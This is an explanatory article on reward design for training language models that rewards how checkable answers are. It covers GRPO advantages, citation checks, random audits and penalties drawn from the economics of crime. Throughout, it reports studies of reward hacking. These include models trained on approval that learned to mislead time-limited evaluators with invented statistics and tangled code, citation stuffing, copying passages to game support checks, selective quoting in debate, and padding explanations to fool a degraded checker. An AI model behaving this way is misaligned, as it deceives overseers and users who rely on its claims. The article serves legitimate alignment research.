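# Rewarding checkability instead of apparent support in AI training

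## Apparent support, checkability and how training rewards are set

A large language model first learns to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers have often taken the scores from raters, people who judge an answer in a few minutes, or from models that imitate them. In that time a rater can see that an answer has citations, gives details and sounds confident, but checking whether the sources support it takes longer.

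Researchers have proposed several methods that change the training score to reward answers for how reliably a limited checker can confirm them. Some check quotations against their sources. Others audit a small random share of answers in depth and penalise the failures, or train a strong model against a weaker one that has to tell the strong model's right answers from its wrong ones. Still others reward an assistant when its rater reaches the correct verdict, or lower an answer's score according to the effort needed to check it.

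### How a score changes a model

The model being trained is called the policy. For any question, it assigns a probability to every possible answer and replies by sampling from that distribution. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a training loop in which the policy answers a batch of questions, a reward model scores the answers, and the optimiser slightly adjusts the policy's parameters. The loop repeats over thousands of batches or more. Live raters are too slow for training at this scale, so the reward model is a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Where a program can check correctness, as in mathematics and code, developers can use its result as the score without changing the rest of the procedure.

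A raw score is not much use by itself, because some questions are easy and every answer to them scores well. What counts is the advantage, or how much better an answer did than could be expected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of a companion course, describes as the go-to algorithm for language models, gets this by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing them with one another. For answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ:

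advantage*ᵢ* = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update then takes the direction in parameter space that would make answer *i* more probable and multiplies it by the advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect.

Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks an assistant about using ibuprofen for back pain, and the policy drafts four answers. Answer A makes five claims, each with a citation. The sources support the first four: ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, it can weaken the effect of lisinopril, the two together can strain the kidneys, and paracetamol is the usual first choice for occasional pain. The fifth claim is that a course of under two weeks is safe for the kidneys, but the cited trial enrolled only healthy adults taking no other medicine.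 Answer B makes the four supported claims and adds that it found no solid evidence on short courses for people taking lisinopril. Answer C gives sound advice with two citations, and answer D tells the patient to ask a doctor. A hurried rater scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the same numbers Lambert uses in a worked example. The last two columns show what happens if a check catches the bad citation and takes 0.5 off answer A's score.

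| Answer | Rater's score | Advantage | Score after the check | Advantage after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: five citations, one bad | 0.8 | +1.39 | 0.3 | −0.96 |
| B: four citations and an admitted gap | 0.6 | +0.28 | 0.6 | +1.35 |
| C: two citations | 0.5 | −0.28 | 0.5 | +0.58 |
| D: refers to a doctor | 0.3 | −1.39 | 0.3 | −0.96 |

Without the check, training most strongly reinforces the answer with the unsupported claim, which is also the claim the patient is most likely to act on. The rater doesn't want to reward bad citations, but if a feature raises scores whether or not the answer is right, the model will produce more of it. Over thousands of updates, a small bias in the raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

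A penalty has no effect when every answer in the group has the same fault, because the advantage is relative. Taking 0.5 off all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged. Training can favour an answer like B only if the policy sometimes drafts one. The advantage is also divided by the standard deviation, so if all the answers score the same except for one that fails a check, the failing answer gets the same negative advantage whether the deduction was tiny or huge. Lambert notes that this division gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and that one variant of GRPO drops it for this reason.

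Most set-ups that learn from human preferences penalize the policy for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the model made before this stage. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find degenerate text that the reward model scores highly. This is an example of reward hacking, which is gaining reward by exploiting gaps in the scoring instead of doing the task well. When a program judges the output, developers often reduce or remove the penalty, reasoning that a correct verdict leaves less to exploit.

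### Apparent support and checkability

Apparent support covers the features that make an answer look well founded to a rater, such as citations, detail and a confident tone, whether or not they hold up when checked. Answer A has more of it than answer B. Answer A's fifth citation fails, but this doesn't reduce its apparent support because the rater never opened the source.

Users seem to reward citations even when the cited source is irrelevant to the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed user votes on answers from models that search the web and found that answers with more citations did better. It then sorted citations by whether the source supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. In its model of user preference, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. These are correlations, and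 answers with many citations may differ in other ways that users like.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), which looked at human votes on answers to research questions, is more encouraging. People preferred fewer but more diverse citations, and they marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. This can be reconciled with the bleaker finding, since raters may well penalize the faults they can easily see and miss the rest. A reader can spot a missing entry in the reference list without leaving the page, but has to open and read a source to find out that it is irrelevant.

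Checkability is how reliably a limited checker can accept an answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. It depends on the checker as much as on the answer. A pharmacist with an hour will judge the same text more reliably than a patient with two minutes. A rater who has time to open only one of answer A's five sources, picked at random, has a one in five chance of opening the bad one, and a rater with time for two has a two in five chance. Even then, the rater has to notice who took part in the trial. If the answer had printed, beside the fifth claim, the sentence from the trial report that describes the participants, the rater could have seen the mismatch in seconds. The claim would be no better supported, but the answer would be far easier to reject. When applied to reasoning, such as a worked solution or a program, checkability is usually called legibility, and researchers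 measure it by how accurately and quickly readers or weaker models can judge the reasoning.

Checkability has two parts, which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues took from the theory of interactive proofs for their paper *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). In the paper, the prover is the model that writes the answer and its supporting argument, and the verifier is whatever accepts or rejects it.

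Completeness means that the prover produces right answers and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects wrong answers, including those a prover has written to deceive it. Each is of little use without the other, because a verifier can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything, and can accept every right answer by accepting everything. In the ibuprofen example, completeness fails if the verifier rejects answer B for admitting a gap, and soundness fails if it accepts answer A.

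Neither people nor neural networks meet these standards perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues used looser versions. They required a prover that is usually right, a verifier that accepts most of the prover's right answers, and a low rate of false acceptance under a limited amount of deliberate attack. They also restricted the attackers to provers from the same family of models as the honest one. Soundness in this sense therefore applies only to a certain class of provers, and a verifier that is sound against one model may not be sound against its successor.

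The clause about deception is included even for a model that nobody has asked to deceive, because reinforcement learning favors whatever scores well. If some wrong answers get past the verifier, training can lead the model to produce them without anything resembling intent.

Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee checkability either. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (Kirchner et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes a model trained on grade-school mathematics with correctness as the only reward. Its accuracy rose, but people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging its solutions as they did with less optimised ones. The reward did not favour clear steps, and the steps became harder to follow.

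### An experiment with training on approval

The study that researchers cite most often in this area is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, September 2024). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The study trained two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The rewards were stand-ins for human approval. The question-answering model's rewards came from a reward model trained on people's judgements. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves.

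Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per reading question and ten per program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on reading, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programming, while the models' correctness barely changed.

Wen and colleagues' headline figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and measure how often evaluators accepted the wrong answer. This false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on reading (24.1 percentage points) and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming (18.3 points). The abstract prints both rises with a percent sign, but they are differences in points. In a second reading experiment, which used a reward model built from general chatbot preferences, the rate rose from 46.7%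 to 70.2%. In the terms above, the evaluators became much less sound as checkers, though they spent as much time as before.

The trained reading model invented more plausible statistics, picked out passages that seemed to favour the wrong option, and kept its argument consistent where the earlier version had contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. When Wen and colleagues instead trained on gold labels (trusted verdicts on whether each answer was right), correctness improved and evaluators accepted wrong answers far less often.

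Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found from the code that the reward model for the reading task never saw the passage, and that the policy saw only a truncated version, too short to settle the question in about 86 to 88% of cases. A model can't learn to answer correctly under those conditions, so it isn't very surprising that it learned to sound correct. Their full write-up, on ICLR Blogposts, includes a rerun of one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer model, prompted it to reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

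Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argued that popular training software commonly cuts text short, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people in a hurry cannot read a long reference text either.

Both points have some force. The critics did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They doubt the size of the effect in an ordinary training run, and the published numbers for the reading task probably overstate it. The critics also found truncation in the programming task, but they would be surprised if it explained most of the effect there. When they cut the reading passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell back to about chance but the reward hacking did not return,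 so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation.

The contrast between the two set-ups is at least as interesting for reward design as the headline result. The policy became more convincing but no more accurate when the scorer could not see the evidence. When both the policy and the scorer could see it, accuracy rose by 23 points, even though the reward model still only predicted human preferences.

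### What a designer can change

Giving the scorer the evidence is one of several ways to reward checkability. A designer can vary what the checker looks at, how often checks happen, how large the penalty for failure is, who does the checking, and who bears the burden of the effort.

Whether answer A gets caught depends on what the check examines. A spot check is a quick test of a sampled part of an answer, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in its source. If answer A quoted the kidney trial word for word, it would pass. A deep audit follows the evidence to the source and determines whether the claim holds, so it would turn up the healthy volunteers. It might also take a pharmacist half an hour, so nobody proposes doing it for every answer. The designer therefore picks an audit probability, *p*, and a penalty, *F*, the reward an answer loses if it fails. The penalty has to be large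 enough for the audit rate. In the table, a deduction of 0.5 was enough to put answer B on top, while a deduction of 0.1 would have left answer A in front even if the check had caught it every time. If only one answer in ten is audited, an answer with a bad citation keeps its bonus the other nine times.

The checker can be a person, another model or a program. Programs cost little to run and are hard to sway with persuasive wording, but they can settle only some kinds of claim. Models also cost little to run, but a policy trained against one for long enough may find the kinds of error it misses. Experts are scarce and have limited time.

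Checking also takes effort. Under ordinary approval training, that effort falls on the rater, who can avoid it by not checking. A designer can instead subtract the checker's effort from the reward, so that answers that are harder to check earn less. A citation to the exact paragraph of a guideline would then earn more than a citation to all three hundred pages of it.

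## How cited evidence is checked and scored

A check that finds one kind of fault in a citation often misses others. In order of increasing effort, a checker can test whether the source exists, whether a quotation appears in it, whether the passage supports the claim, whether the source is reliable, and whether the wider evidence agrees. A program can do the first two checks, but the others need a human reader or a model.

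### What each level catches

A program can check whether a cited paper exists by looking it up. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in the reward for a model that writes peer reviews of computer science papers. The model searches an index of 593,092 papers, and a program then compares each entry in its reference list with the log of search results. If even one entry has no match, the whole review loses 1.0 points. The average score on this part of the reward was −0.82 for the starting model and 0.86 for the trained model, so the check seems to work well against invented references. But the citation reward doesn't depend on what the cited paper says, so the model could cite a real paper for a finding that the paper doesn't contain. The check also wrongly fails real papers that the model remembered from its training and never searched for.

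In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI models argued over questions about short stories that the judges could not read. A tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story's text, and the judges were told to trust only verified quotations. This stops a model from making up a passage but not from quoting selectively. When a single model argued for a wrong answer, it often quoted real passages that seemed to help its case and avoided those that would have refuted it. The human judges tried to draw out the missing passages with questions but usually couldn't, which contributed to 74% of their mistakes in that set-up.

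A judge checks support by reading the passage alongside the claim, and the verdict depends on how much of the source the judge sees. In the ibuprofen example, a judge may well call answer A's fifth claim supported if the passage gives the trial's result, that kidney function did not change, but not who took part. The verdict also depends on the judge's instructions. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to check claims against cited web pages and to count a claim as supported if only the source's title is available and the title looks relevant.

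A passage can fully support a claim and still come from a bad source, such as a shop's page saying that its painkiller is harmless. Designers have mostly dealt with this by limiting what the model can search. InternReviewer can only retrieve papers from its index. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent that could only search Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers. These limits exclude the shop's page, but a careless study among the allowed sources still counts as much as a careful one. Shao and colleagues came closer to grading sources in a separate test with 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. A model judged whether each answer cited the type of evidence the question called for, such as laboratory tests on patients' own cells. A badly run study of the right type would still pass, and they used this score only for evaluation.

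Finally, a reliable source can disagree with most of the others. The same test on gene variants had a criterion for this, which required the answer to contain at least one statement relating its sources to one another. An answer that links two studies that agree and leaves out a third that disagrees would meet it. To catch the omission, the checker has to look for the third study, which means redoing part of the research. An opposing model can sometimes do this work. When Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers, each could bring up passages the other had left out, and human judges picked the wrong answer in 12% of cases, compared with 22% with a single model. Without an opposing model, the search is better left to random deep audits.

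### Why a pass says less than a failure

Suppose a model produces 100 citations and 20 are faulty, including 5 to sources that don't exist. An existence check correctly rejects those 5, but 15 of the 95 citations it passes (about 16%) are still faulty, because the check only establishes that a source exists.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this one-sided verifiability. They measure it with two probabilities:

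*q*(neg) = P(answer is wrong | check rejects it)

*q*(pos) = P(answer is wrong | check passes it)

A check is one-sided when *q*(neg) is close to 1 but *q*(pos) is well above 0. Both were computed for programs, logic puzzles and mathematics, using full answer keys that the training process would not have. The rejected programs and puzzle solutions were always wrong, because the checks tested conditions that every correct answer must meet. Among the programs by a four-billion-parameter model that passed the public tests, between 21% and 64.5% were wrong, depending on the benchmark. Among the puzzle solutions that passed their checks, 73% were wrong. For mathematics, a model checked solutions for errors. When it reported an error, the solution was wrong 95.8% of the time. But it flagged only one in eight of the wrong solutions, and 46.3% of the solutions it passed were wrong.

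Ordinary training treats a pass as proof of success, so it can reinforce an answer that passed by luck or by a trick. Xu and colleagues instead trained on failures alone, lowering the probability of rejected answers and leaving passing ones unlabelled. Their method scales each reduction by the share of the group that passed, so a question on which every attempt failed has no effect. Without this scaling, such questions would push the model away from its failures without indicating a better answer. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of problems that the smaller model solved at least once in sixteen attempts was 46.9% before training, 48.9% with GRPO and 52.9% with the new method.

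They did not test citations, but citation checks that take little compute work in a similar way, with lookups the closest match. But a judge that decides whether a source supports a claim can reject a good claim, so its rejection is strong evidence of a fault, not proof.

### DR Tulu's reward, term by term

DR Tulu is an open model with eight billion parameters that first appeared in November 2025. It searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations. Its search tools return short extracts called snippets, each with an identifier, and the model attaches those identifiers to the statements in its report. Part of its training reward depends on the citations.

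Scoring starts with a program that extracts the claims and the identifiers cited for each. The reward then has a term for whether the citations resolve, which is the existence check:

resolve = distinct cited identifiers that match a retrieved snippet / all distinct cited identifiers

An answer with no citations gets 0 here. Next, a model judge reads each claim alongside all the snippets cited for it, joined together, and grades the support *r* as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). Shao and colleagues call this recall. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one, and *r* is 0 if it did and 1 if it didn't. The judge also marks whether the snippets are relevant to the claim, which they call precision: *p* is 1 if so and 0 if not, and an uncited claim gets 1. The two grades combine into an F1 score for the claim:

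*f* = 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0

The citation reward is a weighted sum of the average *f* over all claims and the share of citations that resolve:

citation reward = 0.6 × average *f* + 0.4 × resolve

Suppose the judge finds the four sound claims in both ibuprofen answers fully supported, giving each claim *f* = 1. Answer A's fifth claim has a relevant snippet from the kidney trial. If the judge calls the support partial, that claim has *f* = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. The average *f* for Answer A's five claims is then 4.67 / 5 = 0.93, and the reward is 0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.96. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

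| Case | Average *f* | Resolve | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, judge sees only the trial's result and finds full support | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, judge finds partial support | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| A, judge finds no support | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| A, fifth identifier invented | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B, admitted gap needs no citation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, judge thinks the admitted gap needs a citation | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

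Answer B, the honest one, outscores answer A only if the judge sees enough of the trial and accepts that "I found no solid evidence" needs no source. If the judge is generous to A and strict with B, A scores 0.96 despite overclaiming, and B scores 0.88.

Partial support earns two thirds of the credit, because the F1 formula combines a support score of 0.5 with a relevance score of 1. Relevance hardly matters for a cited claim, because *f* is 0 whenever the snippets don't support the claim, and snippets that do support it are almost bound to be relevant. The judge grades all the snippets for a claim together, so adding four useless citations to a good one probably wouldn't change the score. Because scores are averaged across claims, one unsupported claim among five lowers the score by 0.12, and one among ten lowers it by 0.06.

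The citation reward is also only one part of the total, and most of the rest concerns content. Shao and colleagues score the content with rubrics, lists of criteria that a model writes for each question after searching for relevant documents. DeepRubric, which follows the same general approach, weights the rubric score at 0.5, the citations at 0.2, the format at 0.2 and the use of search at 0.1. With those weights, a loss of 0.12 on citations lowers the total by 0.024. If the rubric had ten equally weighted criteria, satisfying one more would add 0.05, about twice what the bad citation takes away.

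During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision on a benchmark of scientific literature questions rose from 65.3 to 90.5, and its citation recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6. It is unclear how much of this came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without the citation reward, and the two versions averaged 60.6 and 61.2 respectively over four benchmarks. They conclude that the rubrics drove the gains, which is reasonable for overall quality. But both versions had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the comparison only shows that the reward was unnecessary for the next 650.

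In the main run, the team switched off the citation reward after step 650 because it had stopped improving and the many calls to the judge were greatly slowing training. They switched it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. The model seems to have become worse at citing without the reward, although there was no parallel run to confirm this.

### Rewarding chains of evidence

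DR Tulu's citation reward grades claims one at a time, so a report can score well on citations without its claims adding up to an answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) scores something closer to a whole argument. Its training questions have short, known answers that take several steps to find. A question might ask for the birthplace of the chemist who led the discovery of a certain painkiller at a company founded in a certain city. Before training, a model splits each question into simple statements with blanks for the unknown details: the company was founded in this city, the chemist worked at the company, the chemist led the discovery, and the chemist was born in this place.

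Scoring an attempt takes three steps. A judge model first looks for the name that the response gives to each unknown, and drops any statement that still has a blank. It then checks whether the web pages cited in the response support each remaining statement with the names filled in. Finally, a program checks that each supported statement connects to the final answer through other supported statements. If the agent identifies the company correctly but never identifies the chemist, the fact about the company's founding doesn't count, because it doesn't connect to the final answer. The rubric reward is the share of all the statements that pass all three steps.

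This is combined with a simple outcome reward, *R*ₒ, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

*R* = (1 − *α*) × *R*ₒ + *α* × *R*ₒ × *R̂*ᵣ

Here *R̂*ᵣ is the attempt's rubric reward divided by the highest rubric reward in its group, and *α* is 0.3 in the main experiments. A right answer scores 1 if its chain of evidence earns the highest rubric reward in the group, and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if its chain earns half that reward. A wrong answer scores 0 regardless of its evidence.

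Zhang and colleagues compared this with GRPO on the outcome reward alone, using models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters and four benchmarks of hard search questions. With the context length used in training, accuracy rose by an average of 5.1 points for the small model and 2.6 for the large one. With twice the context, the gains were 8.0 and 6.0. Outcome-only training had taught the agents to settle on an answer that fitted the last few steps of a question without verifying the rest. On questions that all the large agents could solve within the shorter context, the outcome-only agent cited fewer pages than the model it started from (3.5 against 3.8), while the agent trained with the rubric reward cited more (4.3). Its chains were still far from complete, with an average of 5.2 out of 10.1 statements both supported and connected.

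They then removed parts of the method, using the small model. The averages below are over the four benchmarks, with the longer context.

| Training of the small model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3 |
| Outcome reward only (*α* = 0) | 28.7 |
| Full method, *α* = 0.1 | 30.8 |
| Full method, *α* = 0.3 | 36.6 |
| Full method, *α* = 0.5 | 32.4 |
| *α* = 0.3, unknowns need not be named | 34.3 |
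| *α* = 0.3, no connection check | 31.9 |
| *α* = 0.3, wrong answers also earn the rubric reward | 27.1 |

Without the connection check, the agents learned to find things that matched a single statement but had nothing to do with the answer. Rewarding good citations on wrong answers caused the biggest drop in performance and left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. When nearly every attempt in a group is wrong, a wrong attempt with good citations scores above the group's average, so training reinforces it.

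This result is hard to apply to open-ended research, where there is no gold label to make the citation reward conditional on. DR Tulu has to reward good citations without knowing whether the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their way of writing rubrics depends on questions built from known chains of facts. Still, their large model scored 42.0 on a benchmark of open-ended research reports, against 39.3 with outcome-only training, so some of the skill carries over. In a manual review, their judge agreed with people on 95.1% of 164 support verdicts, which is encouraging, but the review covered only ten attempts.

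### Citation stuffing and other ways to game the score

Citation stuffing means adding citations to raise the score when they add no real support. Designers expect it and usually set a limit. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages per answer. Su and colleagues deduct points when there are more than 3.5 citations per source, and want most reviews to list between two and five references. Such limits prevent extreme padding but don't penalize padding below them. Zhang's agents cited about four pages each, so they could have cited three times as many without reaching the limit of 20.

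A model can also exploit the check by copying a retrieved passage word for word and citing it. Its claim will always be supported, though it may say little about the question. Shao and colleagues mainly defend against such tricks by changing the rubrics during training. A model compares several answers to the same question and writes new criteria, including negative ones that penalise tricks such as copying.

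The harm done by gaming is usually hard to measure because there is no true score to compare with the reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. The task is to explain the decisions of a gate, a set of rules that allows or blocks an action by an AI agent. Each case has ten features, such as the tool involved, the target domain and the level of authorisation, and there are 124,416 possible cases. The model has to state the decision and cite the features behind it. For each decision, the program lists every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of features that settles the decision whatever the others are.

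The exact reward combines precision, the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, with recall, the share of one such reason that the model cited. It also deducts points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained a four-billion-parameter model on degraded versions of this checker, while the exact checker scored every answer in the background. One degraded version checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. If three features are enough, those three plus five irrelevant ones are also enough, so padding does not lower the score.

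The model learned this within 150 training steps. By the end, the degraded checker's average score on new cases was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. If those three were the only sufficient reason, the explanation's precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, which gives an F1 of 0.55. Citing only those three would have scored 1. The explanations did not get longer during training, so a length limit would not have caught the padding. Training on the exact reward from the same starting point raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

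A checker that measured recall alone led to the same behaviour, with a final score of 0.974 from the checker and a true score of 0.692. When the checker looked only at whether the decision was right, nearly every answer passed, so in 137 of the 150 steps the scores within each group were all equal and the model learned nothing. A language model serving as judge did no measurable harm in the one run that used it. Arunkumar and colleagues had tested the checkers beforehand on pairs of explanations, and this judge rarely preferred the worse explanation. They suggest running such a test before any training, and adding a precision term to any reward based only on whether the cited reasons are sufficient.

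The harm was smaller when they repeated the experiment with other software and a second model. The checker that ignored padding lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. They couldn't explain the difference. All the models were small, and features of a gate are much simpler than sources in a research report. Still, the weakness the models exploited also exists in citation rewards. DR Tulu's reward has a term called precision, but unlike the precision term in the gate experiment, it doesn't penalize each useless citation.

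A score that includes a proper precision term can still fail to reveal padding. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the padding model on unseen real access policies, it cited nearly every feature and tied for the lowest precision of the models tested. It still got the best F1 score because its recall was so high, at 0.965.

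## Random deep audits and the penalty needed to deter

Checks that run on every answer miss many faults, such as a genuine quotation that omits who took part in a trial, or a report that ignores a contrary study. A deep audit can find these faults, but if each audit takes an expert half an hour, a developer can audit only a small share of answers. The usual proposal is to pick that share at random and set the penalty high enough that unsupported evidence loses reward on average, even though most of it goes undetected.

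### The break-even penalty

Suppose an answer contains a claim that its evidence doesn't support, and that including the claim raises the rater's score by *g*. Once the policy has written the answer, a random draw sends it to an auditor with probability *p*. The auditor finds the fault with probability *d*, and the answer then loses *F*. On average the claim costs the answer *p* × *d* × *F*, so including it pays only while

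*g* > *p* × *d* × *F*

The two sides are equal at the break-even penalty:

*F* = *g* / (*p* × *d*)

In the ibuprofen example, answer A scored 0.8 with its unsupported claim and answer B scored 0.6 without it, so the gain *g* from the claim is 0.2. If the auditor examines 5% of answers and finds such a fault 80% of the time, it catches 4% of these claims, and the break-even penalty is 0.2 / 0.04 = 5. That is 25 times the gain and more than six times the score of the whole answer.

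*g* depends on the best honest alternative. If the policy never drafts anything like answer B or C, its best honest answer is D, which refers the patient to a doctor and scores 0.3. Then *g* is 0.5 and the break-even penalty rises to 12.5. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) works through a similar case, in which a loan applicant can earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than getting the loan. With a 5% chance of detection, faking has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

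Some versions also take back the gain from an answer that fails. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which models one AI agent submitting proposals to another, uses this rule, and it lowers the penalty in the ibuprofen example only from 5 to 4.8. The model also counts the effort of producing the evidence. If honest evidence takes more work than fake evidence, the saving adds to the gain from faking and the penalty has to cover it as well. (The paper's printed condition has the two effort costs the wrong way round, as its own utility formulas show.)

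### False alarms and rare, large penalties

Auditors also fail some well-supported claims. Suppose this happens in 2% of the audits of such claims. With a 5% audit rate and a penalty of 5, a well-supported claim loses 0.05 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.005 on average. This average is small, but it comes from deducting 5 from one well-supported claim in a thousand.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because deterrence depends on how much more an unsupported claim loses than a supported one. If *f* is the false-alarm rate, the break-even penalty becomes *g* / (*p* × (*d* − *f*)), or 5.13 in the example. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same difference, *d* − *f*, in a model that also allows for honest mistakes. If 10% of attempts at a sound answer turn out wrong and 10% of attempts at a misleading one turn out right, the break-even penalty rises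 to 6.4, because honesty then offers less protection from the penalty.

As audits reduce the share of unsupported claims, a larger share of the penalties falls on honest claims. If 10% of claims are unsupported, auditing 1,000 claims produces 80 deserved penalties and 18 undeserved ones. If only 1% are unsupported, it produces 8 deserved penalties and about 20 undeserved ones.

Average losses depend on *p* and *F* only through their product, so a developer could save money by auditing a tenth as many answers and multiplying the penalty by ten. But the variance, which measures how widely the losses scatter around the average, would rise about tenfold.

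| | Audit 5%, penalty 5 | Audit 0.5%, penalty 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, unsupported claim | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average loss, honest claim | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Variance of loss, unsupported claim | 0.96 | 9.96 |
| Variance of loss, honest claim | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Caught per 1,000 unsupported claims | 40 | 4 |

The higher variance makes the training signal noisier, so the policy needs many more answers to learn from it. The scheme with fewer audits also wrongly penalizes fewer honest claims, but each penalty is ten times as large.

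In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, a firm that isn't harmed by accusing honest applicants prefers severe penalties and little detection, whereas a planner who counts the harm to those applicants prefers lighter penalties and more detection. An AI developer has reason to count that harm too, because a policy that loses reward for well-supported claims will make fewer of them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that total welfare is highest when auditing is just strong enough to deter, which is a reason not to set *F* far above break-even as a safety margin.

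### From crime and taxes to training

The argument for rare audits and heavy penalties comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 article, assumed that people commit an offence when its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. For offenders who are neutral about risk, only the product of the chance of conviction and the punishment matters. Catching people requires police and courts, whereas a fine only transfers money, so the cheapest policy is to push the chance of conviction towards zero and raise the fine to match. The case looks stronger in training, where a deduction of 50 is as easy to impose as a deduction of 5.

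Becker also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction affects crime more than the punishment does. This fits his model only if offenders like risk, because they would then prefer a rare, severe loss to a frequent, mild one.

Agnar Sandmo and Michael Allingham applied the same reasoning to tax evasion in 1972. Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic* explains that a taxpayer gains by hiding some income whenever the tax rate exceeds the chance of discovery times the penalty rate on hidden income. This is the break-even condition again, with the tax rate as *g* and the penalty rate as *F*. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, hiding income pays unless the chance of discovery is at least one half. Actual audit rates are well below 10%, so the model seems to predict that almost everyone cheats.

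Critics find that unrealistic, and Sandmo suggests that people may comply anyway because they overestimate the chance of an audit, fear disgrace, or have a bad conscience. In many countries employers also report wages directly to the tax office, so an employee who understates them is almost certain to be found out. In AI training, the closest equivalent is an automatic check on every citation, which raises *p* to 1 for invented sources and leaves the random audits for subtler faults. The reward has no term for disgrace or conscience, so a policy may follow the formula more closely than taxpayers do.

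Studies of crime mostly support the judges' view. Nagin's *Deterrence*, which draws on his 2013 review of the research, concludes from five studies of imprisonment that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the threat of a short but imminent jail term made many more people pay. California's third-strike law threatened 25 years or more for a third serious offence. Arrests were about 20% lower among people who already had two such convictions, but the prison terms probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented. A study of longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, found no apparent effect, and neither did two studies of young people who had just become liable to adult punishment.

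According to a bulletin from the US National Institute of Justice, even very harsh punishment deters poorly when criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. However, a few older studies of taxpayers found that large fines worked better than frequent audits.

Nagin's explanations for the pattern apply only partly to a policy in training. One is that arrest itself brings shame and lost standing, whatever the sentence, and a training score has no equivalent. Another is that adding years to an already long sentence deters little. Similarly, increasing a deduction in GRPO can have little effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the increase.

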